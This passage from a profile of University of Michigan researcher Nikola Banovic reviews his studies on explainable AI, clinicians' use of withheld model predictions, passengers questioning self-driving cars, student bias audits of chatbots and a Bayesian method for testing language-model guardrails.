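They suggest two reasons for the misses. Clinicians may take the missing score as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition. They may also give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily, and seeing a score for a condition makes it come to mind more easily. In the example above, a doctor who sees the high score for heart failure may prescribe diuretics and think less about pneumonia.

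The study did not test either explanation. The researchers had tried to prevent the first by making clinicians confirm, before continuing, that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but clinicians could still have interpreted deferrals differently later. The rate of missed treatment was 13 points higher with withholding than without AI among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. That would make sense if experience teaches people what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older, more often male and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not run significance tests on these subgroups.

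Another possible problem is that the three cases without AI always came first. Fatigue or practice could therefore explain part of any change from the baseline, including the rise in missed treatments. They less easily explain the difference between the two groups with AI, because both groups worked through the survey in the same order.

The test favored selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. To make the filter imperfect, they also hid a few good predictions, about 11% of all those withheld. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, perhaps from a measure of uncertainty like the one in the brain tumor paper, and would let some bad ones through. The 55% is therefore probably optimistic for such a filter, unless clinicians were trained to keep considering the conditions without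 a score.

### The CAREER project

In 2023 Banovic received a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation for a project called "Achieving Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Human-AI Interaction". The foundation gives about 500 of these awards a year to researchers early in their careers. His grant is $582,031 for 2023 to 2028, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*.

Banovic aims to explain AI decisions to end users without making the AI perform worse, according to the University of Michigan's *Nikola Banovic receives NSF CAREER Award to advance explainable AI*. The explanations should cover both how a system reaches its decisions and its overall capabilities, which the chess players misjudged.

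The project draws on theories of sensemaking, which describe how people deal with unfamiliar information. Roughly, people form a provisional account of what is going on, look for relevant information, and revise the account when something does not fit. An explanation based on these theories would let people ask questions and try things out, as Banovic later did with passengers' questions about self-driving cars. For example, a nurse who doubted a risk score could change the patient's age and see whether the score changed. The highlighted X-rays in the *JAMA* trial gave clinicians only one picture per prediction, so their failure leaves open whether the interactive approach will work. Banovic still has to show that it improves people's decisions, since clinicians can receive an explanation and keep making the same mistakes.

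Greater AI literacy could help people "detect and counter untrustworthy AI", according to *How do I know I can trust ChatGPT*, from MIDAS, the university's institute for data and AI. Banovic led a $75,000 grant from the institute on this theme in 2023 and 2024. He also gave a talk on it at the University of Glasgow in May 2023, and in July as a keynote, *Detecting and Countering Untrustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. By the end of the year he had also given the talk at Virginia, Michigan and Toronto.

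## The lab and his university roles since 2024

The University of Michigan's regents approved Banovic's promotion to associate professor, according to The University Record's *Regents approve faculty promotions*, and he has held that rank since 2024. In 2025 he became one of three associate directors of the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society (MIDAS), which had earlier funded his work on AI literacy. The institute helps researchers in every field use AI and has more than 675 affiliated faculty members, according to its *2025 Annual Highlights*. The university also lists him as an affiliate of its Nam Center for Korean Studies.

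Banovic leads the institute's AI Sandbox, a weekly hands-on session that started in 2025. According to MIDAS, staff scientist Nathan Fox manages it. Faculty, researchers and staff bring a laptop and run AI models in their browser, using example data or their own. A session might cover separating the objects in an image or sorting texts into categories. Participants don't need a computer science background. The sessions became popular enough that the institute now requires registration, according to MIDAS's *AI Sandbox*. For October and November 2026, it scheduled live demonstrations of Google's Gemini model, AI in the statistics language R, and software that reads text from images. Researchers can also send in questions about using AI in their own projects.

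### The research group

In March 2026 Banovic had four doctoral students: Snehal Prabhudesai, Jaewoong Choi, Tsedeniya Amare and Ishika Joshi. All the doctoral graduates he lists at Michigan finished in 2025.

| Graduate | Research with Banovic | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Nel Escher | Benefits audit, bankruptcy software | Postdoctoral fellow, UC Berkeley |
| Anindya Das Antar | Multiple sclerosis forecasts, guardrails | Postdoctoral fellow, University of Notre Dame |
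| Sumit Asthana | Privacy, quality of Wikipedia articles | Applied scientist, Microsoft |
| Divya Ramesh | Gig workers managed by algorithms | Assistant professor, UNC Charlotte |

Asthana led a 2024 study of what people do when they learn what an AI has inferred about them. Banovic was the last author. In two experiments, 877 participants answered questions about themselves to get recommendations for public art. They restricted the system's use of inferences that were sensitive or wrong, and of the answers that had led to those inferences.

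The same year, Das Antar led a paper on VIME, a tool for engineers to explore "what-if" questions about models that make a series of decisions. Banovic was again last author. Fourteen machine-learning experts found it easier to identify and explain a model's mistakes with VIME than with an existing set of tools. His group has thus worked on explanations for engineers as well as end users.

Banovic still collaborates regularly with Xun Huan, the engineer who worked on the data-scarcity method and the brain tumor network. Banovic is also a co-investigator on a $75,000 MIDAS project for 2025 and 2026 on when people rely on generative AI. Q. Vera Liao, a co-author of the 2023 study of uncertainty, leads the project.

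The largest current grant Banovic lists is $5.2 million from the US Office of Naval Research for a project on resilience to floods and severe weather, which runs from 2025 to 2029. The office previously provided $2.7 million for a project on decisions about flood risk at military sites. Banovic is a co-leader of both projects. He is also a co-investigator on a National Institutes of Health grant about chronic pain, which runs to 2029. Of the grants still running in 2026, the CAREER award is the only one he leads.

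### What passengers ask a self-driving car

The CAREER project is based on the assumption that people will understand an AI better if they can question it. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) tested this assumption with self-driving cars. Somayeh Molaei had been a postdoctoral researcher in Banovic's lab.

The researchers first studied what people would ask an autonomous car. Seventeen licensed drivers each watched six 30-second videos filmed through a windshield. Two videos showed uneventful drives, two showed near-crashes and two showed crashes. The drivers had to imagine they were passengers in a fully autonomous car and could not take over. After each video, they could type questions to the car. A researcher secretly wrote the replies, using expert notes on the incident.

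The participants asked more than 300 questions, with three or four follow-ups for each main one.

| Purpose of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | Was the light green? |
| Check a guess about what happened | 18.5% | Did rain affect the brakes? |
| Challenge a decision | 18.5% | Why did the car think speeding was safe? |
| Repair trust after an incident | 23.9% | Was anyone hurt? |
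| Learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | How often can it detect road signs? |

Most explanation tools could not answer many of these questions, because they explain the output of one model, while a self-driving car combines several systems and passengers ask about the car as a whole. For example, a picture of what the cameras detected does not help someone who wants to know whether the car recorded the other driver's license number.

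In the main experiment, 83 other people watched videos of three near-crashes and three crashes. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw only the videos, one also read an explanation of each incident, one could ask the car questions, and one could do both. GPT-3 Davinci-003, a language model, now wrote the car's replies from the expert notes. Everyone took a quiz after each incident and a 26-question test of AI literacy about self-driving cars at the end.

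| Condition | Median score, incidents | Median score, AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 56.7 | 64 |
| Questions and answers | 58.3 | 64 |
| Written explanation | 65.1 | 64 |
| Written explanation plus questions and answers | 65.1 | 68 |

The written explanation seems to account for nearly all of the improvement in incident quiz scores. People who could ask questions but had no written explanation did not score significantly higher than people who saw only the videos, and adding questions to the written explanation did not significantly raise scores either. Molaei and colleagues suggest that passengers may not know what to ask. Only 42% of the questions from people without the written explanation were about the incident.

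The quiz also favored the written explanation. The researchers took both the correct answers and the explanations from the same expert records, so anyone who had read the explanation had in effect read many of the answers. The quiz was a reasonable way to check whether people took in the information, but it doesn't show that they could predict what the car would do next or tell when to worry about it.

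Another problem is that the cars in the videos had human drivers. The recordings came from a large study of ordinary driving, in which one woman ran over a curb after searching her glove compartment. The team rewrote the experts' notes from the car's point of view. In one exchange, the car said it had got too close to the vehicle ahead because its attention was on communication. This explanation was presumably based on a note about a distracted driver. A participant in the earlier study asked why communicating with a server took priority over what was happening outside. The experiment can show how people learn about an incident, but the explanations did not describe real decisions by an AI.

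The four-point difference in AI literacy is weak evidence that asking questions helps. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052 across all four conditions, and p = 0.085 when comparing both kinds of explanation with none). The reported statistics also correspond to 74 participants, not 83.

Molaei and colleagues think a written explanation freed people to ask more general questions, and so they learned more about AI. The language model answered 95% of questions about the incidents correctly, but only 48% of the general questions from the group that had both kinds of explanation. About 70% of that group's 366 questions were general, so its members received well over a hundred wrong answers. A current model would probably do much better, so the experiment would be worth repeating with one.

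All the participants wrongly said that self-driving cars cannot recognize a stopped vehicle ahead, possibly because they had just watched six crashes and near-crashes. They underestimated what the technology could do, whereas the participants in the chess experiment thought too highly of a bad adviser.

### Students as auditors

Universities that provide chatbots for coursework often leave students to check the answers themselves. In *Here the GPT made a choice, and every choice can be biased*, Prabhudesai, Kasi and colleagues (2025) tested whether students can do this. Banovic was the last of six authors. The same National Science Foundation grant supported this study and the passenger study. It is almost certainly Banovic's CAREER award, because that is the only grant he lists from the foundation that ran past 2023.

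The 47 participants attended a large public research university in North America and examined a language model that the university had given them. They first looked for problems on their own while thinking aloud, then used a prototype that guided them through an algorithm audit.

A simple audit of this kind changes one detail and keeps everything else the same. For example, a student could ask for a reference letter for an engineer named Emily, then make the same request for James. If James gets praise for technical skill and Emily for helpfulness, the student has a specific difference to investigate. One pair of letters proves little because a language model's answers to the same request can vary, so the student would need to repeat the comparison with more names.

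Students without basic AI literacy had trouble working out what bias in a language model would look like and struggled to evaluate it alone. With the guide, they became more focused and used the model with a clearer purpose. The researchers conclude that universities should not assume students have the skills to check these systems.

That conclusion seems right for the students who struggled. The guide's benefit is harder to judge because everyone worked alone first, and some students might have become more focused with practice anyway. A comparison group that continued without the guide would separate the effect of the guide from that of practice. The analysis was also qualitative, so it describes how the students' thinking changed but doesn't estimate how many more real biases they would catch.

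Checking a chatbot for bias is also harder than checking the Pennsylvania benefits website, because the student has to decide which differences between two letters are unfair.

### Which guardrails help

Developers also add guardrails to language models, which are rules or filters used to block or correct unwanted outputs. An engineer might tell a model that rates résumés to ignore the applicant's name, or to give relevant experience more weight than a university's prestige. After adding ten such rules, the engineer may see the ratings improve without knowing which rules helped. Some may do nothing, and others may interfere with each other.

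Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025), in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, proposed a method for checking whether a model's guardrails work. Given a set of candidate guardrails and evidence of what experts would decide, it looks for the combination that brings the model's outputs closest to that evidence. Das Antar explained in AIhub's *Interview with Anindya Das Antar* (2026) that the method learns probabilities and takes uncertainty into account, rather than just switching guardrails on and off.

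This way of choosing among combinations uses Bayes' rule, which Banovic's team had also used to classify driving episodes. Here it compares combinations of guardrails by P(D | g), the probability of the experts' judgments D if the model with combination g were a good guide to them.

In an invented example with two guardrails, A and B, all four combinations start out equally likely, so the final probability of each is its share of the total:

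| Guardrails | P(D \| g) | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 12.5% |
| A only | 0.04 | 50% |
| B only | 0.01 | 12.5% |
| A and B | 0.02 | 25% |

Adding up the rows that contain each guardrail gives A a probability of 75% and B 37.5%. B makes no difference on its own, and it makes A less effective. An engineer who compared only "both" with "none" would see an improvement and keep B. With ten guardrails there are 1,024 combinations, so a problem like this is easy to miss.

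Das Antar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks: judging the quality of résumés and predicting whether someone will commit another crime (recidivism). In both, the guardrails it selected brought the model's predictions closer to expert expectations. The three researchers filed a US patent application on the method in November 2025.

Matching the experts' judgments is useful only if those judgments are good, though. If the recruiters behind the résumé evidence had marked down people who took time off to raise children, a guardrail telling the model to ignore career gaps would make its ratings fairer but move them further from the recruiters'. The method would then give that guardrail a low probability, and the engineer might remove it.

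Recidivism has a similar problem if the evidence is arrest records. Police don't detect every crime, and they make more arrests where they patrol more. Barring the model from using someone's neighborhood could therefore appear to make its predictions worse, even if the neighborhood mostly reflected where police had patrolled.

More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the method would just reproduce the bias with more confidence. Experts can also be wrong without being prejudiced. In the bankruptcy study, most teams with a law student made the hardship test stricter than judges do. Guardrails chosen to match those teams would have turned away people a court might have helped.

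The method could still help someone notice the problem, because it gives each guardrail its own result. If a rule meant to protect mothers scores badly, an engineer can ask whether the rule is faulty or the recruiters were unfair. The engineer can't tell which from the calculation alone, and would need a separate fairness test or evidence from a source that does not share the recruiters' bias.

### Conferences and press

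In 2026 Banovic and eleven others organized a workshop at CHI in Barcelona on the challenges of human oversight of AI systems. It was the second in a series. Human oversight usually means that a person monitors a system and can reject its output or step in. This can fail, as it did in the hospital experiments he reported with colleagues, where clinicians became less accurate with the biased model even though they were free to ignore it.

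He also chaired a subcommittee for CHI 2026 and has been a program chair of the 2027 Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces since 2025. Program chairs organize the review of submitted papers and decide which to accept. He and Prabhudesai presented their study of uncertainty at the 2023 Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces.

Apple invited him to speak in Pittsburgh in November 2024 and in Cupertino in August 2025 about using design probes to inform and communicate responsible AI policy. Design probes are prototypes that researchers build to see how people respond. The guided audit for students was one of these probes.

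Banovic's list of media coverage includes two articles on generative AI. *Rolling Stone* published one in August 2024 about the images Twitter's chatbot produced. The news agency AFP published the other in March 2025, about whether "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and let AI write it, makes everyone a programmer.
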